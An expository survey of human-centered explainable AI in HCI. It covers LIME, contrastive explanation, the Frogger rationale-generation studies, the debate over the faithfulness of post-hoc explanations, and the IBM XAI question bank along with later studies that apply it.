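# Human-Centered Explainable AI as a Research Agenda in Human-Computer Interaction

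## What human-centered explainable AI is and where it came from

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on giving people understandable information about how an AI system works or why it produced an output. Human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) is a research agenda within human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers. HCXAI starts from who needs an explanation, for what purpose and in what setting, whereas XAI researchers have mostly started from the model. Ehsan and Riedl, then both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced the name in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020).

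Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists the symptoms behind the prediction and gives each a relative weight. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. They wrote that a doctor can use this list to make an informed decision about whether to trust the model. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) discussed the same example in *Questioning the AI* and doubted that the list meets a doctor's needs or adds much to a clinical tool.

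The doctor already knew that sneezing and headache are symptoms of flu, but she still does not know why the model predicted flu rather than a cold, how often it is wrong about patients like this one, which patients its training data covered, or what further finding would change its prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues did acknowledge that interpretability depends on the audience, and they had a much better example of their own. They applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation revealed that predictions rested on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A developer who sees this can clean the data and train a better model. LIME's list of weighted features helps this developer,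 but the same kind of list is of little use to the doctor, who cannot retrain the model.

### Forms of explanation

Some models, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few terms, need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that such models can perform as well as opaque ones in many settings, especially where the data are well structured and the features meaningful. Developers often choose an opaque model anyway, such as a deep neural network, because it performs better on their data, takes less manual preparation or comes ready-made. They must then add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that is produced afterward and does not have to describe the model's actual computation.

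Most post-hoc explanations take one of four forms. The examples below are invented for the flu model.

| Form | What the user receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each input contributed to the prediction | "Headache added most to the flu score, sneezing somewhat less." |
| Rules | Conditions under which the model gives this output | "If fever and headache are both present, the output is flu." |
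| Examples | Similar cases with the same output | "Here are three earlier patients with the same prediction." |
| Counterfactual | A change in the input that would have changed the output | "Without the headache, the output would have been 'no flu'." |

Each form can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's overall logic. For example, "for this patient, headache mattered most" is local, while "across all patients, fever matters most" is global. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that is very important overall may be irrelevant to a particular prediction.

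LIME shows how a local explanation comes about. The program takes the patient's record, switches some of the recorded features off at random, and runs the model on each altered copy. It gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original. Then it fits a simple linear model to these results, and the coefficients of that simple model become the list that the doctor sees. Formally, the explanation of a case $x$ is

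$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[ L_x(f, g) + \Omega(g) \big]$$

where $f$ is the original model, $g$ is a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models, $L_x$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on inputs close to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. Only $\Omega$ has anything to do with the reader. In practice it was a cap on the number of features, and although Ribeiro and colleagues remarked that the cap could vary with what a user can handle, they kept it constant and left the variation to future work.

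The other worry about post-hoc methods is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. LIME's linear approximation holds only near the case being explained, and if the model behaves erratically even there, no faithful linear explanation may exist. Ehsan and Riedl's explanations were much less closely tied to the model. They recorded people thinking aloud as they explained moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They then trained a neural network on the recordings to explain an AI agent's moves as if a human had made them. The agent used only a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, but one version of the explaining network used the whole screen, so its explanations could cite things that had played no part in the agent's choice. Participants preferred the more detailed rationales when the context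 allowed.

People can like an explanation that doesn't accurately reflect how a system works. Whether this is a problem depends partly on what the explanation is for. Liao and Varshney argue that someone who only wants to predict a system's behavior may do well with approximate rules, while someone diagnosing a fault may need the causal chain. They say developers have a duty to find the limits of an approximate explanation and tell people about them, but concede that the field lacks principled ways to do either.

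### Before 2020

AI researchers were working on explanation decades ago for expert systems, programs that reasoned from encoded human knowledge. Interest then declined, and Liao and Varshney describe the present work as a second wave, set off by the popularity of machine learning.

Meanwhile, HCI researchers kept working on the problem under other names. Liao and colleagues trace this work through recommender systems, debugging tools and context-aware applications, which adapt to a user's situation. Lim and Dey's work on context-aware applications matters most for what followed. They gave people scenarios, collected the questions they asked about the system's behavior, and sorted these into "intelligibility types": why, why not, how, what if, how certain, and several more. They gathered these questions before deciding what the software should explain, then used the types to build a toolkit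 that generated explanations.

The second wave mostly took the opposite approach. Methods for explaining opaque models multiplied, and by 2020 dozens of algorithms produced feature lists like the one in the flu example. Companies released toolkits that packaged these algorithms, and European data protection law required "meaningful information about the logic involved" for people affected by automated decisions. Yet Liao and Varshney found relatively few successful uses in real applications.

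*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) argued that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition of what makes an explanation good, and that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps a lay user. (This is Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne, not Sarah Miller of IBM, who co-wrote *Questioning the AI*.) His evidence that researchers relied on intuition was thin, a small sample of XAI papers that rarely cited social science. He had much stronger support for his remedy, which was to draw on research into how people explain things to each other. He surveyed over 250 publications on the subject from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and identified several findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know.

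Miller's best-known point is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. He imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labeled an image a spider rather than a beetle, the program should mention the eight legs, because beetles have six. It doesn't need to list every other difference, such as the number of wings.

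Miller's next point is that explanations are selected. People pick one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number, and cognitive biases affect which ones they pick. They also find causes more satisfying than bare statistics, so the most probable explanation is not always the best one for the listener. Explanations are also social. One person passes knowledge to another, usually in conversation, and adapts it to what she thinks the other already believes. Judged by this account, the flu list is selective, but it has no foil and is not adapted to what a doctor already knows.

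Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter companion piece, draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that answering such a question requires only the difference between two cases, so many causes of the event can be left unexamined. Many designers confuse contrastive explanations with the counterfactual form in the table. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a counterfactual explanation identifies a minimal change to the input that would lead to another outcome, while a contrastive one clarifies the difference between two outcomes. The two differ when there are a dozen possible diagnoses but nearly coincide when the only options are "flu" and "no flu".

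According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and holds that traditional theories could accommodate the ones that are. This may not matter much for design, since an explanation of one case against another is simpler to produce than a complete account of the model. A more practical problem is that Miller's evidence concerns how people explain things to each other. He extends it to machines using an argument from de Graaf and Malle, that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human-like explanations from them. This is plausible, but only studies with users of actual systems can settle whether it is true.

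### The movement since 2020

User studies had been done by then, and according to Liao and colleagues, they showed that explanations tended to improve people's understanding of AI systems but had mixed findings on trust and acceptance. Two groups responded in papers from early 2020. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM and built a bank of the questions that users ask about AI. Ehsan and Riedl made a conceptual argument around the question "explainable to whom?", noting that the engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger may need different explanations. They also urged a sociotechnical approach, which treats a system as the technology together with the people, organizations and rules around it.

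Ehsan later described three turns in his own work in The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*. He turned first to the machine, asking whether an agent could produce plain-English reasons, then to the human, asking whether people found those reasons plausible, and finally to the sociotechnical. He illustrates the last turn with a consulting job. A technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewalls, but the analysts hardly used it, even though it was accurate and came with explanations. The company first thought of improving the model and the explanations. After interviews and observation, Ehsan concluded that the problem was who took the blame for mistakes. His account is a recollection without usage figures, so it illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it.

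The movement began meeting regularly in 2021, with a workshop at CHI, the main annual conference in HCI. Ehsan, Riedl, Q. Vera Liao and five others called it *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, according to the references in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024). Operationalizing meant turning a point of view into something designers and engineers could use. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues subtitled the second workshop, in 2022, "Beyond Opening the Black-Box of AI".

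The proposal for the third workshop, by Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues (2023) and also titled *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, contains the slogan that many later papers repeat: who opens the black box matters at least as much as how. The organizers wanted frameworks for analysis, design guidelines, evaluation methods that transfer between settings, and principles for accountability.

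Large language models then led Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024) to ask, in the proposal for the fourth *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* workshop, whether opening the box was still a realistic goal. They also asked for the same four products as the year before, in almost the same words, which suggests that the field still needed them. The title of the fifth workshop, *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of subjects, listing participatory civic AI, benchmarks for language models, "XAI hallucinations" and responsible AI audits.

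The sixth workshop, held in Barcelona on 13 April 2026, focused on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan several steps ahead and use software tools to carry them out. According to the organizers' description in the CHI 2026 program, older systems produced a single output that could be explained, but an agent can set off a cascade of actions with real consequences. Users need to understand these actions, their risks, and even why a response takes so long. The organizers argue that existing XAI methods do not deal with this, and they admit that their own expanded frameworks struggle too. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026), a contribution to the workshop, used the psychology of information seeking and of cognitive biases to revisit whether users want explanations.

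The organizers also write that the series has built a strong community with important impact. They are not neutral judges, and Ehsan and Andreas Riener have been among the organizers all six times. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026), written for a conference on conversational interfaces, provides some outside support, crediting HCXAI with countering the assumption that technical fidelity is enough. It also argues that when a system explains itself in conversation, the timing, the tone and how misunderstandings are repaired all shape what the user takes away, and that these need their own human-centered study.

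Researchers in this field rely on several kinds of evidence that cannot replace one another. A conceptual argument can expose a bad assumption but cannot establish how often it causes harm. Interviews reveal the needs and worries people can put into words, which may not match how they behave. Trying a design method on a real product can show that it works there, but gives little evidence that it would work elsewhere. Scenario studies collect reactions to systems that have not been built yet, from participants who have nothing at stake. Researchers need controlled experiments to establish cause and effect, though the results may hold only for the task and participants studied. Field observation shows what people do at work, but too much changes at once to isolate the effect of an explanation. Counts of the literature measure what researchers have studied and with whom, so they provide only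 indirect evidence about users.

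## The argument that opening the model is not enough

In the 2020 paper that gave HCXAI its name, Ehsan and Riedl did not criticize any particular XAI algorithm. They questioned an assumption behind most of them, that explainability is a property of the model. Perhaps, they suggested, the "ability" in the word belongs to the person interpreting the model, or to the two together. They never set out their argument in numbered steps, but it runs roughly like this:

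1. An explanation is for someone, and what makes it adequate depends on who that person is and what they need to do.
2. Where AI systems have serious consequences, that person almost always works within an organization and answers to other people in it.
3. Facts about the model do not include facts about the person or the organization.
4. Therefore, facts about the model alone cannot settle whether a system is explainable.

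The conclusion follows, but it is more modest than the slogan about who opens the black box. The argument does not show that facts about the model are unnecessary or matter less than facts about people.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is an empirical claim, and Ehsan and Riedl support it mostly with a hypothetical case. An engineer has to decide how large a set of cloud servers her company should rent. The company's services may crash if the set is too small, and the company wastes money if it is too large. An AI system recommends a size and supports the recommendation with data on past usage. Ehsan and Riedl doubt that the data will make her confident enough to accept it, because she is accountable to several other teams. They suggest adding signals from those teams, such as upvotes.

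They say their ongoing work showed that an organization's culture strongly affects people's confidence in acting on such recommendations, but they give no data. They also propose an experiment to compare the confidence of people who see only technical explanations with that of people who also see social signals. Measuring confidence would not be enough, because colleagues can all be wrong. Researchers would also have to check whether the upvotes led to better decisions.

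### Critical Technical Practice

Ehsan and Riedl took their method from Phil Agre, an AI researcher who later became a social scientist. Agre called it Critical Technical Practice, and Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, describes it as doing technical work while questioning its foundations to find new things to build. In Ehsan and Riedl's summary, a researcher identifies a field's core assumptions, notices what they marginalize, moves it to the center, and builds technology around it.

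Agre criticized the assumption that intelligence consists of reasoning inside the head, where an agent makes a plan and then carries it out. In *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), he tried to shift AI research from cognition toward activity, which he described as "concrete undertakings in the world". He and David Chapman had already worked on Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising instead of following a plan. According to *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025), Agre saw AI as a kind of mathematized philosophy, shaped by metaphors that could have been different. The "black box" is one such metaphor, because it suggests that everything worth knowing is inside.

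Agre came to doubt that a field can break completely with its assumptions. Pengi, the program he wrote with Chapman, had an overhead view of its world, like the diagrams in AI papers, so it kept part of the approach they wanted to replace. An HCXAI project can likewise put the user at the center and still keep the old goal of getting the user to accept the output.

Ehsan and Riedl raise this problem in a scenario partly inspired by their work with radiology teams. An AI system sets the order in which radiologists at a large hospital review their cases. A bad ordering might delay a report or leave an emergency trauma patient waiting. A conventional XAI team would show why the system ranked a case highly and hope that radiologists followed the ranking. A team using Critical Technical Practice would first ask whether getting radiologists to accept the ranking is the right goal, and might instead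 design explanations that encourage reasonable skepticism.

Ehsan and Riedl would combine this with two established design methods. In value-sensitive design, designers account for human values throughout a project. The hospital team would run exercises with stakeholders to find out what radiologists, the administration and the insurance industry each want from the system, and where these wishes conflict. For example, if administrators care about deadlines and radiologists care about severity, an explanation that mentions only severity leaves out a choice someone made. Participatory design shares power with users at every stage. Radiologists would help decide what the system should explain and whether it should rank cases at all, whereas in an ordinary user study they would only rate a finished explanation.

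These are sensible proposals, but Ehsan and Riedl have no results from the hospital. They also don't say how to evaluate an explanation meant to prompt reflection. More skepticism isn't always better, because a radiologist who doubts every ranking gains nothing from the system.

### The Frogger studies

Ehsan and Riedl's main case study was the agent that played *Frogger*. They called its spoken-style reasons "rationales" and developed them in two phases.

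In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) collected 225 pairs of actions and reasons from 12 people who thought aloud as they played a game. This was too little data to train a neural network, so the researchers wrote a grammar that generated similar sentences for every situation in the game. The trained network produced a sentence of the right type in 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on the map, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common type. They called this measure "accuracy", but it only shows whether a sentence suited the situation according to the grammar, not whether it explained why the agent moved.

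They then asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. Three robots made identical moves. One gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical utility values. Participants ranked the numerical robot lowest and the robot that gave rationales highest. They liked that it explained itself, gave enough detail, and was entertaining and relatable; one said it felt like a friend. A few thought it talked too much.

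Agents of this kind typically choose the move with the highest utility value, so the least popular robot probably came closest to reporting how it chose. But participants may simply have preferred sentences to numbers. No robot gave a faithful reason in plain English, so the study doesn't show that people prefer unfaithful explanations to faithful ones.

In the second phase, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) dropped the grammar and used over 2,000 samples collected from 60 players. The game paused after each move while the player explained it aloud, and players could correct the transcript. The researchers then trained two versions of the network. The "focused-view" version used only the agent's own window and tended to give short reasons about the next step. The "complete-view" version used the whole board and tended to give longer reasons about what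 lay further ahead. For a move to the right, the focused-view version's reason was avoiding nearby cars, while the complete-view version's was being "more centered" and having more time to react.

In the first of two studies, 128 people compared the network's reasons with reasons picked at random from the players' transcripts and with the best human reasons, as chosen by three researchers. They rated each reason for confidence in the agent, human-likeness, justification and understandability. The network's reasons scored well above the random ones and below the best human ones. In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly:

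| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that did something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

Participants valued reasons that described the scene correctly, read clearly, sounded like something they might say themselves, and showed planning and a grasp of the rules. Detail often mattered more than good grammar. Ehsan and Riedl noticed hints that people familiar with computing judged the reasons differently from others, which fits their first premise. The studies could not test the second premise, since each participant judged a game alone. Ehsan and Riedl accept that *Frogger* looks unrepresentative, but argue that it is risky to try such systems in critical settings before researchers understand the human factors.

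The network was designed to give plausible reasons, and the researchers said these need not reflect the agent's decision process. Its input was the board, the frog's position and latest move, and the number of lives left, which is roughly what a spectator sees. It included nothing about how the agent weighed its options. In the 2019 studies, Ehsan and colleagues had the network explain moves taken from human players, so participants were not judging the agent's own moves.

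Many participants nonetheless treated the reasons as evidence about the machine. One wanted the complete view to fix "a problem within that reasoning" after a failure. But if the complete view attributes a failure to a truck outside the agent's window, a user who tries to correct how the agent handles distant trucks will waste their time. Participants preferred the complete view for diagnosing mistakes, although it was the more likely of the two versions to mislead them about the cause.

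### How wide is "explanation"?

Four years later, in the age of chatbots, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) restated and broadened their position in *Explainable AI Reloaded*. They define an explanation as an answer to a why-question and want to explain the "human-AI assemblage", the model together with the people who use it. Their best example is a facial recognition system that misclassified women of color more often than other people. The demographic makeup of the training data can explain this, even though it isn't a fact about the model's internal workings.

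*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) had proposed a narrower definition, in which an explainable AI gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear to a particular audience. This definition takes the audience into account, but the thing to be explained is still the system's functioning.

Koch and Fortes Rey (2020) want to combine ordinary XAI with human-centered explainability. Their workshop paper, *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, which they posted online in 2025, uses the example of an online store that suggests a product. Ordinary XAI would show which data led to the suggestion, such as earlier purchases. Human-centered explainability, as they define it, would explain how the product fits the current search and what advantages it has over the alternatives.

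In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) proposes that colleagues help explain the AI's behavior too, and that users be told whose interests shaped the system's design, training and selection.

Calling this an explanation stretches the word, since a shop assistant who had never heard of the recommender could compare two laptops just as well. The comparison answers "why should I buy this?" rather than "why did the system suggest this?", although the first question may be the one the shopper cares about. Social transparency, which shows users how colleagues handled the AI's past outputs, often doesn't explain the AI's output either, since a colleague's reason for rejecting a price doesn't reveal why the model proposed it.

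Ehsan and Riedl judge whether an explanation is useful by its "actionability", meaning what a user can do with the information. This is a good test of usefulness but a poor definition of explanation, because a price list is also actionable. If a bank owes a rejected applicant information about the logic of its decision, recommending another loan doesn't provide that information, even though the applicant can act on the recommendation.

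*Position* (2026) draws on surveys of the literature and of researchers and practitioners to argue that the field has no consensus on what an explanation is. Even feature importance has no agreed formal definition, and different approaches can contradict one another. The paper's remedy, stated in its subtitle, is to prioritize foundations over ad hoc methods. Agre wanted almost the opposite, a practice that would "embrace the impossibility of foundations". Formal definitions would help when two methods give a doctor conflicting lists of symptoms, but they would not tell anyone which question the doctor needs answered.

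Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, handle the ambiguity more practically by asking what role an explanation will play, what its audience knows, and what the system can access about its own reasoning. If a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, the developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the crash was meant to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible. The paper agrees with Ehsan and Riedl about the audience, but adds that the system's access to its own reasoning limits what it can validly explain.

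### Convincing but unfaithful reasons

The *Frogger* rationales do badly by that last standard. Gilpin and colleagues also warn against relying on users' approval, since systems could win trust without deserving it. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were satisfied with "placebic" information that merely had the form of an explanation. The *Frogger* raters were somewhat more discerning, and marked down random reasons that had the form of explanations but didn't fit the scene. However, they could see only whether a reason fit the board, and had no way to check whether it matched how the agent chose its move.

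Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject post-hoc explanation as a way of building users' trust. They argue that if an explanatory model were completely faithful to the original model, the original would no longer be a black box, so any post-hoc explanation of a real black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They want domain experts to verify a system's outputs, and would reserve interpretability for faithful technical analysis. They explicitly exclude human-centered perspectives, but their criticism still applies to the rationales, which are post-hoc explanations for ordinary users. The criticism is too strict as a general rule, though, because researchers can measure how closely an approximation follows a model, and a partly faithful explanation with known limits can be useful.

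Ehsan and Riedl's reply draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. People communicate effectively by putting their thoughts into words, even though nobody can match each thought to a process in the brain. In the same way, they argue, explanations generated without access to the model can still give users actionable information. But a person who explains her own move at least remembers what she saw and intended, whereas the *Frogger* network had only learned what other people said about their moves.

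In a stronger example from the same paper, the user asks a language model easier, related questions whose answers they can check. This tests the model's behavior, again without opening the model. It shows that people can learn about a system from the outside, which is a much better claim than saying any plausible reason will do.

The wording of the rationales is a large part of the problem. "I moved right to avoid the truck" reads as a report of the agent's reason. "A human player might move right here to avoid the truck" would be honest and would still help someone learn the game. It explains why the move is sensible in *Frogger*, which doesn't depend on why the agent made it.

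*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) contrasts judging explanations by their faithfulness to the model with judging them by how well they help people make sense of a situation. Faithfulness alone is not enough. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which greater transparency did not necessarily help people detect errors. This result supports Ehsan and Riedl's conclusion better than anything in the *Frogger* studies. The same paper treats understanding as something to score objectively, separately from liking, clarity or trust. The *Frogger* researchers could have measured understanding this way without opening the model, by asking participants to predict the agent's next move, but they collected only ratings, preferences and comments.

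## Interviews with designers and the XAI question bank

In 2020, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, whose job is to work out what users need and agree with engineers on what the team can build. This brought them closer to the users of real products than Ehsan and Riedl, who had not asked such users what they wanted to know. The existing guidance on choosing among XAI methods was written for data scientists and gave designers little help in deciding which method would suit a doctor or a sales manager.

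The researchers treated each need for explanation as a question someone might ask about the AI. They wrote a list of these questions, called the XAI question bank, which they used to prompt the designers and then extended with what the designers told them.

### How they built the bank

Liao and colleagues derived their questions from the answers that existing methods could give. They surveyed post-hoc methods and sorted them by what the user sees, ignoring differences that matter only to engineers, such as which types of model a method works on. This produced a list of nine methods in four groups: those that describe the whole model, explain one prediction, show how the output changes when the input does, or give examples.

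They then matched each method to the questions it could answer. Four of Lim and Dey's intelligibility types carried over directly: how, why, why not and what if. Existing methods could also answer two questions outside those types. "How to be that" asks for the smallest change that would produce a different prediction, and "how to still be this" asks for the largest change that would leave the prediction unchanged. They also added three categories of descriptive questions, about the system's training data, output and performance.

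The table gives one question from each of the nine categories. "Instance" means a single case, such as one patient. The answers in the last three rows follow *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), a later guide that bases a design process on the question bank.

| Category | Example question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | What is the system's overall logic? | Global feature importance; rules or a decision tree that approximate the model |
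| Why | Why is this instance given this prediction? | Local feature importance; rules the case satisfies; similar cases with the same prediction |
| Why not | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? | Features that would change the prediction; similar cases with a different prediction |
| What if | What would the system predict if this feature changed? | A display of how the prediction varies with the feature |
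| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | Counterfactual features or examples |
| How to still be this | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? | Rules or feature ranges that guarantee the prediction |
| Input | What is the source of the data? | Documentation of the data's source, size, coverage and possible biases |
| Output | What kind of output does the system give? | Documentation of the system's scope and how to use its output |
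| Performance | How often does the system make mistakes? | Performance figures; the uncertainty of each prediction; known limitations |

Some methods answer a question only part of the time. For example, a decision tree that imitates the whole model can often show why the model predicted flu for a particular patient, but the tree may not match the model for that patient. Four other XAI experts reviewed the mapping of methods to questions.

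The researchers started from existing XAI methods because they wanted to see how far those methods would go in real products. Apart from the descriptive questions, this limited the first version of the bank to questions that XAI researchers already had some way of answering. Any other questions had to come from the interviews.

### The interviews

The practitioners worked on 16 products, including a customer service chatbot and tools for doctors and supply-chain managers. Most were designers or user researchers, though the group also included a data scientist and a project manager. Eleven of the products gave users some description of the data or the algorithm, but only six explained individual decisions.

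Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes by video. The interviewer first asked the designer to choose a product and list the questions its users would ask about the AI. The interviewer then showed the cards on a shared online whiteboard. Each card had a category's main question and a few examples, and the designer said whether users had asked such questions or in what situations they might. To save time, "why" and "why not" shared a card, as did the three counterfactual categories ("what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this"). There were six cards, plus a blank one for anything missing. If time allowed, the designer ranked the cards by priority. Three team leads, who each oversaw several products, mostly discussed the general state of explainability instead.

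From about 1,000 minutes of recordings, the researchers coded 607 passages related to explainability and identified 170 user questions. Of these, 124 fit the bank's categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. The remaining 24 yielded five new forms of question, which they put in a tenth group called "Others". They also added new questions within the nine existing categories, such as one about sample size.

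Covering nearly three quarters of the questions doesn't show that the bank is close to complete, because its categories are broad. Any question about training data counts as covered, even if the original bank had nothing like it. The total also includes questions that came up later in the interviews, when the cards could have suggested them. The 46 questions that didn't fit are more informative because they came up even though the cards didn't cover them.

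### What the designers reported

Designers often ranked the "why" card at the top and reported "why" questions for every product. Users tended to ask why after a surprising result, and they wanted to act on the answer. A designer of a supply-chain tool explained that a user who sees a predicted delay needs to know the cause to choose what to do next. The user can't do anything about a delay caused by weather, but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call.

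Surprised users often want to know why the system did not give the answer they expected, and the designers had trouble answering that question. One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, had looked at LIME. It could identify an item's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better. Designers of text-based products had a similar problem with highlighted keywords, which could make the system's errors look even stranger.

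The table does list methods for answering "why not", but they were fairly new and few commercial products used them. They also need Miller's foil, the alternative the user had in mind, which the model often has no access to. Liao and colleagues therefore suggested letting users name the outcome they expected and ask follow-up questions.

Performance repeatedly ranked last, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions, which surprised the researchers. Designers were reluctant to show accuracy figures because they thought lay users would struggle to interpret them and that accuracy on test data might not match what users experienced. Confidence scores were no more popular, and one designer called them "a stupid and hard to use metric".

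Users still care how often a system is wrong. The same designers reported questions about what kinds of mistakes a system makes and whether it is good enough for a particular job. One pointed out that doctors who are afraid of missing a tumor will put up with many false alarms. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show them how many tumors the system misses. The designers objected mostly to the percentages, and the low ranking may reflect how teams usually present performance more than what users want to know.

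The counterfactual card also ranked low, and the interviews produced only three user questions of this type. But few products offered such explanations, and earlier research suggested that people ask for more kinds of explanation once they know about them. Several designers became interested when they saw the card. One imagined a supply-chain manager adjusting a recommendation and seeing the effect on cost.

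Questions about training data and output came up mainly when people were starting to use a system. The most common question about output was how to make the best use of it, which no XAI algorithm can answer. The amount of detail people wanted about the system's overall logic varied a lot. Some users with an AI background asked about technical details, while one designer thought "keywords matching" was enough explanation for their product.

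The questions that fit no category were about how the system would change over time, how users could change it, why it used certain data or ignored other data, and what the technical terms meant. Some users also wanted to know how other people had fared with the system. The researchers suggested that these users needed "social explanations", an idea close to social transparency.

Designers also gave reasons for not providing explanations. Doctors did not want their work interrupted, and companies wanted to protect proprietary data and had legal or marketing concerns about exposing the algorithm. An explanation could also reveal reasoning that users considered wrong or outdated, which made the product, in one designer's words, a "victim of trying to be too transparent". Liao and colleagues describe the result as unnecessary aversion, and sometimes it would be, but users who lose confidence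 after seeing bad reasoning may well be right to do so.

### What designers cannot tell us

The study is good evidence that people ask the questions in the bank, but poor evidence of how often they ask each one. No users took part. The designers reported what they remembered users asking or imagined they would ask. The researchers had recruited designers who knew their users well, but designers with a product to ship may best remember the requests their team could act on. All 20 worked for one company, mostly on tools for consequential decisions, and they described products of 2019, before chatbots built on large language models were common. The rankings are even weaker evidence, because designers sorted the cards only when time allowed.

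*What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?* (2020) collected questions more directly, through a chatbot that discussed a prediction model. People could ask it anything, including questions it could not answer, so the questions are in users' own words and are not limited to those that available explanation methods can answer. However, the model predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, so nobody's work or health depended on the answers.

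### Trying the bank on users

Google Scholar listed 434 citations of the IBM study by May 2023, but Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, found that few researchers had applied the question bank and none had tested it directly with end users. The team tested it with 12 art historians, who thought aloud for about 25 minutes while using an AI image search tool for their own research. The tool finds museum images that look alike and lets users choose how it measures similarity. The team never prompted the historians to ask for explanations. Three team members then coded the transcripts using the bank's 49 questions and marked anything that didn't fit.

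The researchers found 11 questions to add to the bank. The historians wanted to know which museum an image came from, how many images the tool could recommend, and why it showed anything before they had searched. They asked how the settings affected the results, whereas the bank covered only parameters that developers set. They also asked whether the system learned from their use of it and who was responsible for the system. Two of the new questions, about what users can do with the system and what a particular button does, went into a new category for the user interface.

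Liao and colleagues had left usability needs like these out of the bank because the existing guidelines did not tell designers how to meet them. Sipos and colleagues object that a need exists whether or not anyone knows how to meet it. They are right about that, but a question about a button is a request for a label or a help page. If that counts as a need for explainability, so does almost any confusion about software. Their questions about responsibility and about learning from users are much better additions, because they concern the AI and could affect whether someone should use it.

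The researchers spent a lot of time telling the bank's questions apart, and often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?". Even they found terms such as "top rules" unclear. They wrote definitions for all the questions but had not yet tested them on anyone else. They recommend that teams agree on what each question means for their own product.

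*Information That Matters* (2024) extended the bank to people who know little about AI but may be affected by its decisions. Participants asked questions to decide whether to adopt an employment prediction system and a health monitoring system, and the researchers answered aloud. The "XAI Novice Question Bank" covers data, system context, system usage and system specifications. The information participants wanted also depended on the risks and benefits they already associated with the system, so two people with the same role and equally little expertise may need different explanations.

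In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) studied a public website that estimates a woman's chance of having a baby over six cycles of in vitro fertilization. They used the XAI question bank to sort four years of feedback, which came to 31 comments from 22 patients after cleaning. Apart from problems with the interface, the most common theme was why the tool had not considered something about the patient. One woman with severe endometriosis noticed that the tool never asked about it and assumed that her real chances were lower than the estimate.

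The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict live birth, and the website didn't tell her this. A feature-importance list would not have helped, because it covers only the features a model uses. The right answer also depends on why a feature is missing. Developers may have tested and dropped it, excluded it because of earlier research, had too few cases to learn from, or never had the data. The tool used a form of logistic regression, one of the simpler and more readable types of model, so showing how the model worked would not have solved the problem.

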